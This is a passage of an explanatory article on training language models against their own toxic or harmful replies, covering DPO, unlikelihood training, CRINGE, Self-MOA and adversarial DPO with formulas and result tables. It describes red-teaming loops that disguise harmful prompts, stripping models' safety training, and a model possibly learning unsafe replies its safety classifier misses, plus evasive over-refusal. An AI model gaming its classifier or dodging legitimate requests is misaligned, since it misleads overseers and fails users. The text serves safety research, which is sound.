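# Contrastive fine-tuning on a language model's own unsafe outputs

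## Toxic prompts, safety fine-tuning and learning from bad examples

Contrastive fine-tuning trains a language model to stop giving its own harmful replies. Developers collect prompts that tend to draw such replies, have the model or a closely related one answer them, and mark the harmful answers. They then train the model so that each marked answer becomes less probable than a better reply to the same prompt. Most safety training uses different examples. Refusal training uses only good replies, and ordinary preference training compares better and worse replies that may come from any source, including human writers and stronger models.

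Training a language model against its own unsafe outputs dates from at least 2019, when researchers tried it on small chatbots that tended to insult people. Later work applied it to assistants that answer requests for help with crimes and weapons. Several experiments cut harmful replies to almost none. In others, closely related training made a model more likely to comply with unsafe requests, because of how these models assign probability.

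### How a model gives a reply its probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the computation. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write in this form:

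$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the reply, *y_k* is its *k*-th token, *y_{<k}* is the tokens before it, and θ is the model's adjustable parameters. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then "cannot" 0.4, and then "help" 0.9. The reply has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Replies of normal length have very small probabilities, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

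The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so training that makes a harmful reply less likely always makes other replies more likely. Those replies may be good, bad or gibberish.

### Abusive talk and requests for harmful help

A toxic prompt is an input that tends to draw a harmful reply, and the experiments use two quite different sorts.

One danger is that the model joins in when a user insults someone or says something hateful. *The Cringe Loss* (Adolphs, Gao and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the training data, because toxic remarks on the internet very often get toxic replies, and chatbots trained on these exchanges learn to respond the same way. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) describes Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a large collection of abusive conversations. Crowdworkers tried to get offensive replies from bots, usually by using offensive language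 themselves or asking inappropriate, probing questions, and labeled every bot reply as safe or unsafe. According to *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (2025), the collection holds about 5,800 dialogues and 79,000 utterances, 40% of them marked offensive.

The other sort is a request for harmful help, such as a tutorial on building a weapon, and it may be politely worded. Attackers often wrap such a request in a jailbreak, text designed to get past the model's safety training, or they force the reply to begin with compliant words.

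The difference affects what counts as a failure. As *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out, help with a harmful activity may have to be correct and usable before it does damage, whereas with harassment the output itself can be the harm. The difference also affects what a good reply looks like. A flat refusal suits a request for bomb-making steps but is an odd response to somebody who is angry and swearing.

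### Refusal training and the reply it leaves out

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example replies. In refusal training, the examples for harmful requests are refusals. Training works by reducing a number, the loss, and for SFT that number is the cross-entropy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, write the refusal part as

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_s)}\left[\log P_\theta(y_s \mid x)\right]$$

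where *y_s* is the safe reply and the symbol 𝔼 means an average over the training examples. If the model gives a refusal a probability of 0.18, the loss is −ln 0.18, or 1.71; at 0.6 it is down to 0.51. Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a refusal for each, and mixed in 1,000 ordinary dialogues, since a model trained on refusals alone may start refusing everything.

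The harmful answer does not appear in this formula, so it loses probability only because the refusal gains some. At each position, the training step raises the logit of the correct token and lowers each other logit in proportion to its token's current probability. If the correct first token is "Sorry" and the model currently gives 0.3 each to "Sure" and "Unfortunately", the step lowers both of their logits by the same amount, even though "Sure" probably begins a harmful answer and "Unfortunately" begins a good refusal.

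Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, made this complaint about a different fault, models repeating themselves. They divided the vocabulary at each step into the correct token, known bad tokens and irrelevant tokens, and observed that cross-entropy does not distinguish the bad tokens from the irrelevant ones.

A second gap in refusal training is that it adjusts the model's next-token probabilities only along the text of the refusal, never partway through a harmful answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that many jailbreaks exploit this by getting a fragment of harmful text into the reply, which the model then continues.

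### Direct preference optimization

Preference training brings the bad reply into the loss. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare pairs of replies, fits a separate reward model to their choices, and then trains the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one loss could do the job without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. The direct preference optimization (DPO) loss is

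$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\right], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The chosen response is *y_w* and the rejected response is *y_l*. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, so Δ_w and Δ_l measure how much training has raised or lowered each response's log-probability. The loss subtracts the rejected response's shift from the chosen one's. The function σ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one. The constant β sets how much a given shift counts.

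For example, the reference model might give a short refusal to a harmful request with probability 0.10 and a short harmful answer with probability 0.20. In this example, β is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| State of the model | Refusal (chosen) | Harmful answer (rejected) | All other replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Refusal doubles, harmful answer falls to a quarter | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
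| Refusal halves, harmful answer falls to a sixteenth | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.9375 | 0.12 |

In the second row, the refusal's probability has doubled and the harmful answer's has fallen to a quarter, so the ratio between them has grown eightfold. σ is then 8/9, and the loss, −ln(8/9), is 0.12. With β at 0.1, the same shift would lower the loss only to 0.59, so with a small β the model must change much more before the loss is low. Each pair also counts for less as training goes on, because DPO weights a pair by how wrongly the model still ranks it, as Rafailov and colleagues show. Here the weight drops from 1/2 to 1/9.

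The last row has the same loss as the one above it, even though the refusal has become less likely, because DPO rewards only the gap. Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability. This does no damage if the probability goes to other refusals, but no term in the loss ensures that it does.

### Lowering a bad reply against an alternative

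The simplest way to use a bad reply is to train the model to make it less likely. He and Glass (2019) proposed this in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, which finds undesirable outputs from a trained chatbot and lowers their probability. For malicious replies, they wrote 500 hostile sentences by hand and searched for inputs that would make the model produce them. A sentence counted as a hit if, for some input, the model gave each of its words a higher probability than it gave the average word in real replies. On a set of technical-support chats, the hit rate fell from 16.4% to zero for the sentences used in training, and from 12.6% to 2% for 500 similar sentences held back for testing. On telephone conversations, the rate for held-back sentences fell only from 27.6% to 13.4%, but adding paraphrases of the training sentences lowered it further.

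He and Glass found in early trials that the model needed ordinary training on good replies alongside the penalties to keep its original quality. They also found that common words in the hostile sentences, such as "you" and "are", sometimes became improbable in normal text, so they had to exempt those words from the penalty.

That side effect is to be expected when a penalty specifies no alternative. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, used a gentler penalty, −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the unwanted token. But their analysis shows that when *p* is above one half and the penalty has full weight, the training step still raises every other token in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues replaced this penalty with a loss that depends only on the difference between the unwanted token's logit and the correct token's,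 and leaves the other logits alone. They tested it on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model that tended to repeat itself. Repeated four-word sequences made up 51% of its output with ordinary training, 34% with the token-level penalty and 0.8% with the contrastive loss, compared with 1.1% in human text. However, the contrastive loss made the model's predictions on short passages markedly worse. These results are about repetition, so they support the design of the loss more than any claim about safety.

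In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the training text was human writing, so the correct next word was always known. A toxic reply has no known correct alternative, so contrastive fine-tuning for safety needs a source for one. Developers sample replies to toxic prompts, have human raters or a classifier label them, and train the model to make the harmful ones less likely relative to an alternative. In DPO, the alternative is a better reply to the same prompt. CRINGE, the method of Adolphs and colleagues, takes an alternative for each token from the model's own more likely choices. Negative preference optimization (NPO), a relative of DPO, uses only rejected responses, so researchers usually add refusal training to provide the alternative.

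### Whose bad replies?

The argument for using the model's own replies is that they contain the errors it actually makes. Welleck and colleagues argue more generally that a model learns from human text but at run time continues its own text, which differs, so a penalty applied only to human text misses many of the contexts where errors occur. Kim and Lee (2024), in *Adversarial DPO*, similarly hypothesize that a model learns more from toxic replies it could produce itself than from ones it would never produce.

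Training a model against harmful answers written by someone else can do little to make it safer if it was already very unlikely to give them. For example, DPO can lower the loss by reducing the probability of such an answer from one in a billion to one in a trillion, but users won't notice the difference. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found experimentally that pairs drawn entirely from a model's own output produced safer models than pairs that included text from other models.

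A model that already refuses 99 requests in 100 produces only one harmful sample per hundred tries, and fewer as training succeeds, even though it may still give many harmful answers when jailbroken well. Researchers have therefore broadened what they count as a model's "own output", and their work is hard to compare without distinguishing three senses of the phrase.

*Direct samples* are the model's replies to the unmodified prompt. They are strictly on-policy if they come from the current model or a very recent version of it. The standard DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues begins with two direct samples from the starting model and a human preference between them.

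*Induced samples* come from a model that someone has prompted or tuned to be harmful. Kim and Lee train their chatbot to write toxic replies whenever a special control token appears, then use those replies as negative examples for the same model. Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a separate copy of the model on a small set of harmful answers until it complies with harmful requests, and collect what it writes. Both methods solve the shortage of unsafe samples, but users may never see such replies unless they make a similar effort to induce them.

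*Borrowed replies* come from a source other than the model being trained. He and Glass's hostile sentences are borrowed, although the search for inputs tied them to the model's actual weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues had an "uncensored" variant of Meta's Llama 3 write the harmful answers, then used them to train both a Llama 3.1 model and a Mistral model. These answers may be fairly similar to what the Llama model would write itself, but there is less reason to expect that for the Mistral model.

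### Measuring the result

Most experiments score replies with a safety classifier, a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The unsafe rate is the share of replies it labels unsafe. This method is easy to run and repeat, but it can mislead when the same classifier labels the training data and scores the test replies, because the trained model may have learned to produce unsafe replies that the classifier misses. Adolphs and colleagues used one classifier for both, but also checked their results with an unrelated tool, the Perspective API.

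Studies of harmful requests usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer, but they define success in different ways. *HarmBench* (2024), a collection of harmful requests with its own scoring model, lists earlier studies that judged success by searching for set phrases, asking GPT-4, training a classifier or reading the replies. Wang and colleagues have GPT-4o grade harmfulness from 1 to 5 and count only the 5s, so a reply graded 4 counts as a successful defence. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* adds that some percentages count single answers, while others count requests with at least one success in several attempts. If each attempt independently works 10% of the time, ten attempts will succeed at least once 65% of the time. ASRs from different papers therefore can't be compared reliably without checking how each paper judged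 success and counted attempts.

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the better studies also measure how useful the model remains. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the refusal rate separately, to distinguish refusals from safe replies that answer the prompt. XSTest is the common test for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues use 250 of its questions, which are harmless but look dangerous.

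Chatbots can also fail in a less obvious way, by being evasive and answering an abusive remark with something vague or empty. Kim and Lee use GPT-4 to judge whether each reply is evasive, coherent or toxic. They compared its judgements with human ones on 300 replies and got an agreement score (F1) of 0.776 out of 1, which is decent but leaves room for doubt about small differences.

General-ability tests are used to check whether fine-tuning has made the model worse at other tasks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, HellaSwag tests whether the model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage, and MT-Bench uses a strong model to grade open-ended answers. The chatbot studies more often measure the word overlap between the model's replies in ordinary conversation and human replies. None of these tests would detect a model that has become dull or preachy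 only when somebody swears at it, so an unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence that the model hasn't become evasive.

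## CRINGE: penalising a chatbot's toxic replies token by token

In 2022, Adolphs and colleagues, mainly at Meta AI, developed CRINGE ("ContRastive Iterative Negative GEneration"), a procedure for training a chatbot against toxic replies. At each token of a toxic reply, the loss makes that token less likely relative to another one the model might have used there. After a first round of training, the model answers the training prompts, a classifier labels the answers, and the model trains again with them added to the data.

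### Unlikelihood training

CRINGE is a successor to unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues devised to reduce repetition. Unlikelihood training penalises an unwanted token of probability *p* with a loss of −log(1 − *p*). This loss is 2.30 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.01, so the penalty shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

Welleck and colleagues applied this penalty in two ways. While training on human text, they penalized tokens that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next token. They also had the model write its own continuations of passages and penalized every token in a repeated phrase. A simple program can find repeated phrases, so nobody had to label the model's output. Fewer than 1,500 training updates of this second kind cut repetition substantially.

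A simple program can't recognize a toxic reply, so training against toxicity needs labeled examples. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (2020) applied the unlikelihood penalty to collected examples of what a chatbot should not do, which made its replies more logically consistent. Adolphs and colleagues used the same approach for safety, as a baseline for their own method. It applies the penalty to every token of a toxic reply and ordinary cross-entropy training to every token of a safe one.

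### The CRINGE loss

CRINGE trains on safe replies in the same way but replaces the penalty on toxic ones. At each position in a toxic reply, the training program sets aside the token that the reply actually contains, keeps the highest-scoring tokens among the rest (five of them in the safety experiment), and picks one at random according to their probabilities. The loss then compares two logits:

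$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\left(1 + e^{\,s_{\text{neg}} - s_{\text{pos}}}\right)$$

The toxic reply's token has the logit *s*<sub>neg</sub>, and the alternative has the logit *s*<sub>pos</sub>. The loss is close to zero when *s*<sub>pos</sub> is far above *s*<sub>neg</sub> and large when it is far below. The DPO loss has the same shape, but it compares whole replies and measures them against a reference model. A constant, α, sets the weight of the CRINGE loss relative to the cross-entropy on safe replies.

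Suppose the training data contains the toxic reply "You are an idiot", and training has reached the last word. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model knows only four words that could come next. The table shows one training step with each loss, assuming that each logit moves by exactly the slope of the loss and that CRINGE has drawn "imbecile" as its alternative.

| Word | Logit | Probability | Unlikelihood: change in logit | Unlikelihood: new probability | CRINGE: change in logit | CRINGE: new probability |
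|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiot (the bad token) | 2.0 | 53% | −0.53 | 33% | −0.62 | 28% |
| imbecile | 1.5 | 32% | +0.37 | 49% | +0.62 | 58% |
| artist | 0.5 | 12% | +0.13 | 14% | 0 | 12% |
| expert | −1.0 | 3% | +0.03 | 3% | 0 | 3% |

Unlikelihood lowers the logit of "idiot" by that word's probability, 0.53, and raises the other words' logits by the same total, split in proportion to their probabilities. CRINGE moves only two logits. It lowers "idiot" and raises "imbecile" by 0.62, the probability of "idiot" if those two words were the only options. In a real model, the same parameters produce all the logits, so a training step would change the others too. The table shows only the direction in which each loss pushes the logits.

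The two methods are more alike than they look in the table. CRINGE would draw "imbecile" 69% of the time, "artist" 25% and "expert" 6%, so over many draws it also raises the other words roughly in proportion to their probabilities. The methods differ more when many words are plausible and each has a low probability. Suppose the bad token has a probability of 1% and the alternative 2%. Unlikelihood lowers the bad token's logit by 0.01, while CRINGE lowers it by about 0.33, because the bad token has a one-in-three probability when compared with that alternative alone. This difference follows from the formulas and may partly explain why CRINGE did better in the experiments.

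### Alternatives that are just as bad

In the example, drawing "imbecile" barely changes the chance of an insult, which is 85% before the step and 86% after it. If CRINGE had drawn "expert" instead, the chance would have fallen to 74%. The loss doesn't check whether the alternative is better than the token it replaces. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model is already good enough to suggest reasonable candidates. That assumption is least reliable when a chatbot that has learned from hostile exchanges is answering an insult, because several of its most likely next words may also be hostile.

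The loss also penalizes harmless words. "You", "are" and "an" all belong to the toxic reply, so the loss makes each of them less likely relative to some alternative. He and Glass had to exempt common words from their penalty for this reason. CRINGE has no such exemption, so it relies on the training on safe replies to keep ordinary words likely.

Khalatbari, Bang and colleagues (2023), in *Learn What NOT to Learn*, get their alternatives from a safer source. They fine-tune two extra chatbots, one on safe conversation and one on toxic conversation, and freeze both. Their loss, for a chatbot with next-token probabilities *p*, is

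$$J = \xi\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}} - \gamma\, d_{\text{JS}}(p,\, p_{\text{toxic}}) + \lambda\, d_{\text{JS}}(p,\, p_{\text{safe}})$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy training. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, *d*<sub>JS</sub>, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and the three Greek letters set the weight of each term. Training lowers the loss by moving the chatbot's probabilities closer to the safe model's and further from the toxic model's. If the safe model gives both "idiot" and "imbecile" a low probability after "You are an", lowering the probability of one word doesn't raise the other's. Developers have to train and run two more models, but they can discard both after training the chatbot.

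### The training loop

CRINGE can also correct a bad alternative later, through its training loop:

1. Train the model on the labeled data until it stops improving.
2. Have it reply to the prompts in the original training set.
3. Have a classifier mark each reply as safe or toxic.
4. Add the replies to the training data and start again.

If the first round has taught the model to say "imbecile" instead of "idiot", a reply containing "imbecile" may turn up at step 2. If the classifier marks that reply as toxic, the second round will penalise it. The classifier is the only check on such substitutions. Human reviewers could label the replies instead, but Adolphs and colleagues warn that when a chatbot learns from its users, some will deliberately give it false feedback.

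The model's own replies enter the training data only in the second round. The first round uses text from three human-labeled datasets, including Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and a large set of Wikipedia comments. Most of the conversation data in these datasets consists of single remarks with no preceding prompt. Adolphs and colleagues followed the experimental setup of *DIRECTOR* (Arora, Shuster and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same remark as both the prompt and the reply. A toxic example of this kind trains the model not to repeat an insult word for word, which is only a small part of responding well to abuse.

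The second round penalizes the model's toxic replies and also trains the model in the ordinary way on replies that the classifier marks as safe. Any improvement in that round may therefore come from the penalties, from the safe examples, or from more training. Adolphs and colleagues did not run the experiments that would separate these effects.

### The test on WikiToxic prompts

The safety experiment used a 400-million-parameter BlenderBot chatbot trained on Reddit conversations. The test prompts were abusive Wikipedia comments from the WikiToxic dataset. Adolphs and colleagues measured the share of replies that a classifier judged safe, and the chatbot's word overlap (F1) with human replies in ConvAI2, a collection of everyday conversations.

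| Method | Safe replies, main classifier | Safe replies, Perspective API | F1 in ordinary conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 59.4% | 77.2% | 15.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 93.8% | 16.5 |
| DIRECTOR | 95.2% | 100.0% | 16.4 |
| CRINGE, one round | 94.5% | 97.5% | 16.5 |
| CRINGE, with the loop | 99.9% | 99.9% | 16.6 |

Unlikelihood and one round of CRINGE start from the same chatbot and the same labeled examples, so comparing them is the fairest test of the loss itself. The main classifier flagged 13.3% of replies as unsafe after unlikelihood training and 5.5% after CRINGE. The loop then cut this to 0.1%.

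DIRECTOR, a method by Arora and colleagues, did about as well as one round of CRINGE. DIRECTOR adds a second output layer to estimate how safe each possible next token is, and combines these estimates with the usual probabilities as the chatbot writes. CRINGE does not change the model's design, so developers can apply it more easily to an existing chatbot.

Filtering the original chatbot's replies worked much less well. Arora and colleagues had the same classifier pick the safest of several candidate replies, and only 74.6% of its choices passed. For roughly a quarter of the prompts, the classifier rated every candidate unsafe. Filtering, unlike training, can't change what the chatbot tends to say.

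The F1 scores show no loss of quality in ordinary conversation, but CRINGE's replies to abuse could be evasive. The three replies that Adolphs and colleagues print all begin with "I'm sorry". In one, the chatbot responds to an obscene remark by apologising and then saying, "Do you have any pets? I have a cat." This is safer than the original chatbot's reply, which agreed with the remark, but it dodges what the user said. Arora and colleagues noticed the same tendency in DIRECTOR, whose replies to toxic prompts were sometimes generic or off topic, and suggested this might be a good strategy. Neither group measured how often it happened.

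The WikiToxic test is also a poor measure of how CRINGE handles unfamiliar kinds of abuse, because its prompts come from the same collection as some of the training data. In another experiment, Adolphs and colleagues trained a larger chatbot on about 22,000 conversations in which people had marked each of the bot's replies as good or bad. On topics missing from the training data, F1 was 18.4 after one round of CRINGE and fell to 17.8 with the loop. They suspect that the model had begun to overfit, learning details of its training examples that did not carry over to new ones.

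### How far to trust the 99.9%

The same classifier produced the main safety scores and labeled the model's replies for the second round of training, so the rise from 94.5% to 99.9% in that round may partly reflect toxic replies that the classifier misses. Even in the first round, the chatbot and the classifier had learned from the same human-labeled datasets, so they could share any blind spots in them.

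For this reason, the check with the Perspective API in the paper's appendix is important. The API scores toxicity by a different technique and was not used in training. It classed 2.5% of replies as unsafe after one round of CRINGE and 0.1% after the loop, so the second round's improvement was not specific to one classifier. The ranking at the top did change, with DIRECTOR a tenth of a point ahead of CRINGE, but that gap is too small to favour either.

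The Perspective API may simply be easier to satisfy. It passed 77.2% of the original chatbot's replies, while the main classifier passed 59.4%. People were stricter than both. Arora and colleagues asked human raters to judge replies to 150 WikiToxic prompts:

| Chatbot | Judged safe by people (150 replies) | Judged safe by the classifier (full test) |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 36% | 60.7% |
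| DIRECTOR | 71% | 90.3% |

People found about three times as many unsafe replies from DIRECTOR as the classifier did. Adolphs and colleagues used this classifier and reported no human ratings of safety, so a human panel would probably have rated fewer than 99.9% of CRINGE's replies safe, though the size of the gap is unknown. The human ratings of DIRECTOR still support the broader finding that training on labeled toxic replies makes a chatbot much safer, since DIRECTOR learned from the same kind of data and the share of its replies rated safe roughly doubled.

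### Self-MOA: prompts that follow the model's failures

CRINGE uses the same prompts in every round, so the loop has less to learn from as the model improves. In March 2026, Saha, Halder and colleagues described Self-MOA ("Self Multi-Objective Alignment"), a loop that also writes new prompts aimed at the model's current weaknesses, in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* It deals mostly with requests for harmful help. They tested it on four assistants with one to two billion parameters: Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3.2, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

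These assistants already had some safety training, which Saha and colleagues first removed by fine-tuning each model on 15,582 harmful questions with harmful answers. The resulting models readily complied with harmful requests and provided a clear baseline for judging the loop.

In each of 15 rounds, the loop took 1,000 prompts from a pool that started with 12,400 harmful requests. One helper model wrote a new version of each prompt, and another disguised its purpose, for example by presenting it as research for a novel. The assistant then answered each disguised prompt several times. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, scored the answers for safety, and another model scored them for helpfulness. If a prompt drew at least one answer that was both unsafe and useful to the person asking, its new version joined the pool. The successful prompts also served as training data for the helper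 models, so the attacks shifted toward the assistant's remaining weaknesses.

The assistant's answers to the same prompt supplied the training pairs. Self-MOA sorts them by helpfulness and pairs the most helpful answer with the least helpful, the second most helpful with the second least, and so on. It keeps a pair if the two answers differ enough in helpfulness or safety. The more helpful answer is the chosen response, and the less helpful one is the rejected response. Each time about 1,000 pairs had accumulated, Saha and colleagues trained the assistant on them with a variant of DPO:

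$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\Delta_w - \Delta_l - 0.99\,(m_w - m_l)\big]\Big)$$

The terms Δ<sub>w</sub> and Δ<sub>l</sub> are the same as in ordinary DPO. The new terms, *m*<sub>w</sub> and *m*<sub>l</sub>, are the safety scores of the two responses. The weight of 0.99 gives safety nearly as much influence as the method allows.

That influence is less direct than one would expect from the weight. The safety scores are fixed numbers for each pair, so every training step still raises the more helpful answer relative to the less helpful one. The safety term only makes the step larger when the more helpful answer is also the safer one, and smaller when it is less safe. CRINGE always penalizes the reply labeled toxic, but Self-MOA can train the model weakly toward an unsafe answer if that answer scored as more helpful. Self-MOA's safety gains presumably come from the many pairs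 in which the safer answer was also more helpful.

Saha and colleagues compared the Self-MOA models with the stripped models and with models trained by the same method on PKU-RLHF, a fixed set of about 70,000 human-labeled pairs. Self-MOA used between a sixth and an eleventh as much data. A scoring model not used in training rated the answers, which avoids CRINGE's problem of using the same classifier for training and evaluation.

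| Change with Self-MOA | Compared with the stripped models | Compared with PKU-RLHF training |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, six sets of harmful prompts | 41.2% better | 17.1% better |
| Helpfulness, the same prompts | 9.4% lower | 6.75% lower |
| Safety, SALAD-Bench (a large collection of harmful prompts) | 35.0% better | 12.3% better |
| Helpfulness, SALAD-Bench | 0.3% higher | 7.5% higher |
| Helpfulness, harmless prompts | 4.1% lower | 0.71% higher |

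These are relative changes in average scores, so they can't be compared with CRINGE's percentages of safe replies. Some loss of helpfulness on harmful prompts is a good sign, because an assistant that explains how to commit a crime scores as helpful. The drop on harmless prompts is a drawback, although PKU-RLHF training caused a similar drop. On general-ability tests, all four models improved slightly on HellaSwag compared with the stripped versions, but became worse at LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The largest fall was about five percentage points.

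The human ratings are less favorable to Self-MOA. Four annotators scored each model's answers to 30 prompts, with one annotator per item. On their scale, 3 means minor safety concerns or generally acceptable content, and 5 means completely safe.

| Average human safety rating | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped model | 2.10 | 2.97 | 2.43 | 2.77 |
| Self-MOA | 3.20 | 3.30 | 3.83 | 3.67 |
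| PKU-RLHF training | 2.13 | 3.67 | 3.37 | 3.80 |

Every model became safer with Self-MOA, but only Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 did better with it than with PKU-RLHF. Saha and colleagues report an average advantage of 7.94% over PKU-RLHF, which comes entirely from Gemma 2, where PKU-RLHF training had hardly any effect. Across the other three models, the average rating is 3.60 for Self-MOA and 3.61 for PKU-RLHF. Matching a human-labeled data set with far fewer pairs, none labeled by humans, is useful, especially for a small team. But none of the four models reached an average of 4, the rating for "mostly safe".

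Self-MOA shows that a loop can keep finding new failures to train on after the original prompts have stopped working. It doesn't show how much the new prompts help, because the PKU-RLHF models differed in their prompts, answers and labels all at once. Running the same loop on fixed prompts would isolate their effect. Removing the safety training gave the loop plenty of unsafe answers to work with, and Saha and colleagues say their early experiments suggest results may differ for models that still have that training.

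## Adversarial DPO: a model taught to produce its own toxic replies on command

Kim and Lee taught a chatbot to be toxic on command, whereas Saha and colleagues removed safety training to get unsafe answers. Kim and Lee used the control token "[TOXIC]" to elicit toxic replies, which served as negative examples in a variant of DPO called adversarial DPO (ADPO). The finished chatbot was slightly more toxic than one trained with ordinary DPO, but much less evasive.

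### Three replies to every prompt

Kim and Lee started from Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. Most of their conversations came from an Anthropic preference dataset in which people talk to an AI assistant and pick the better of two replies. They took a tenth of it, about 16,000 dialogues, and used 40% of those for SFT and 60% for preference training. They also added about 8,000 conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue to the SFT data. Each of these ended in an unsafe reply, and they put the token right after the user's last remark.

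After this stage, the chatbot gives a toxic reply when the token is present and an ordinary one otherwise. Kim and Lee call it the "inner toxic model" when the token is present. Because the chatbot uses the same parameters in both cases, these toxic replies should be close to what it might write without the token.

Kim and Lee then deleted the final reply from each dialogue in the remaining 60% and had the chatbot write three new ones, two without the token and one with it. A larger Llama 2 model, tuned for chat, compared the two ordinary replies and labeled one chosen and the other rejected. Kim and Lee told it to look for a reply that was coherent, helpful, not toxic and not evasive. If it found both replies acceptable, or neither, they dropped the dialogue.

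The toxic reply went into the training data without any such check. In one example, a user asks how to make crystal meth. The chosen reply declines because making it is illegal. The rejected reply agrees to share what it knows but asks for more explanation. The reply labeled toxic disclaims any experience with methamphetamine and offers to talk about psychedelic drugs instead, which is hardly worse than the rejected reply. Kim and Lee don't report how many of the replies written with the token were actually toxic.

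### What the loss adds to DPO

ADPO scores the chatbot with a reward minus a penalty:

$$R = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \gamma \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)}$$

The first term, the reward, is the shift in log-probability that DPO uses. The second term uses π_tox, a frozen copy of the starting model with the token switched on. It rises as the chatbot, without the token, becomes less likely to give the toxic reply, *y_t*. The constants β and γ set the weights of the two terms.

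Preference training needs a comparison between replies, so the final loss sets each of these terms against the same quantity for a contrasting reply:

$$R_\beta = \beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$$

$$R_\gamma = \gamma\left(\log \frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(R_\beta + R_\gamma)\right]$$

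*R_β* is exactly the quantity inside the DPO loss, where Δ_w and Δ_l are the shifts in log-probability of the chosen response, *y_w*, and the rejected one, *y_l*. *R_γ* turns out to be a second DPO comparison. It sets the chosen response against the toxic one and uses the toxic mode as the reference model. (In the last lines of the derivation in the paper's appendix, the fractions in the penalty are upside down, which would reward toxic replies. The formulas above follow the main text.)

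The best ADPO model used β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2. With these values, each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen reply with a weight of 0.5 and lowers those of the rejected and toxic replies with weights of 0.3 and 0.2.

The frozen toxic mode also affects which examples count most. Suppose that, without the token, the chatbot gives a short chosen reply a probability of 0.10 and a short toxic reply 0.02. With the token, the figures are 0.01 and 0.20. At the start of training *R_β* is zero, because the chatbot and the reference model are identical, and *R_γ* is

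$$0.2 \times \left(\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} - \ln\frac{0.01}{0.20}\right) = 0.92$$

The training step weights an example by 1 − σ(*R_β* + *R_γ*), which is 0.28 here. If the token had not changed the two probabilities, *R_γ* would be zero and the weight would be 0.50. ADPO therefore concentrates on toxic replies that the chatbot would readily give without the token, which are the ones users are most likely to see. This is a sensible property for the loss, though Kim and Lee don't discuss it.

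### Less evasive, but no less toxic

Kim and Lee tested the chatbots on 772 conversations held out from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and on Blended Skill Talk, a collection of ordinary two-person conversations. GPT-4 judged, yes or no, whether each reply was toxic, evasive or coherent.

| Training | Toxic, adversarial | Evasive, adversarial | Coherent, adversarial | Evasive, ordinary | Coherent, ordinary |
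|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without toxic dialogues | 4.7% | 35.1% | 86.0% | 9.4% | 91.3% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 91.5% | 23.7% | 81.5% |
| SFT with [TOXIC] dialogues | 13.3% | 31.7% | 73.8% | 2.2% | 98.5% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 89.8% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| The same, then ADPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 92.6% | 2.7% | 98.0% |

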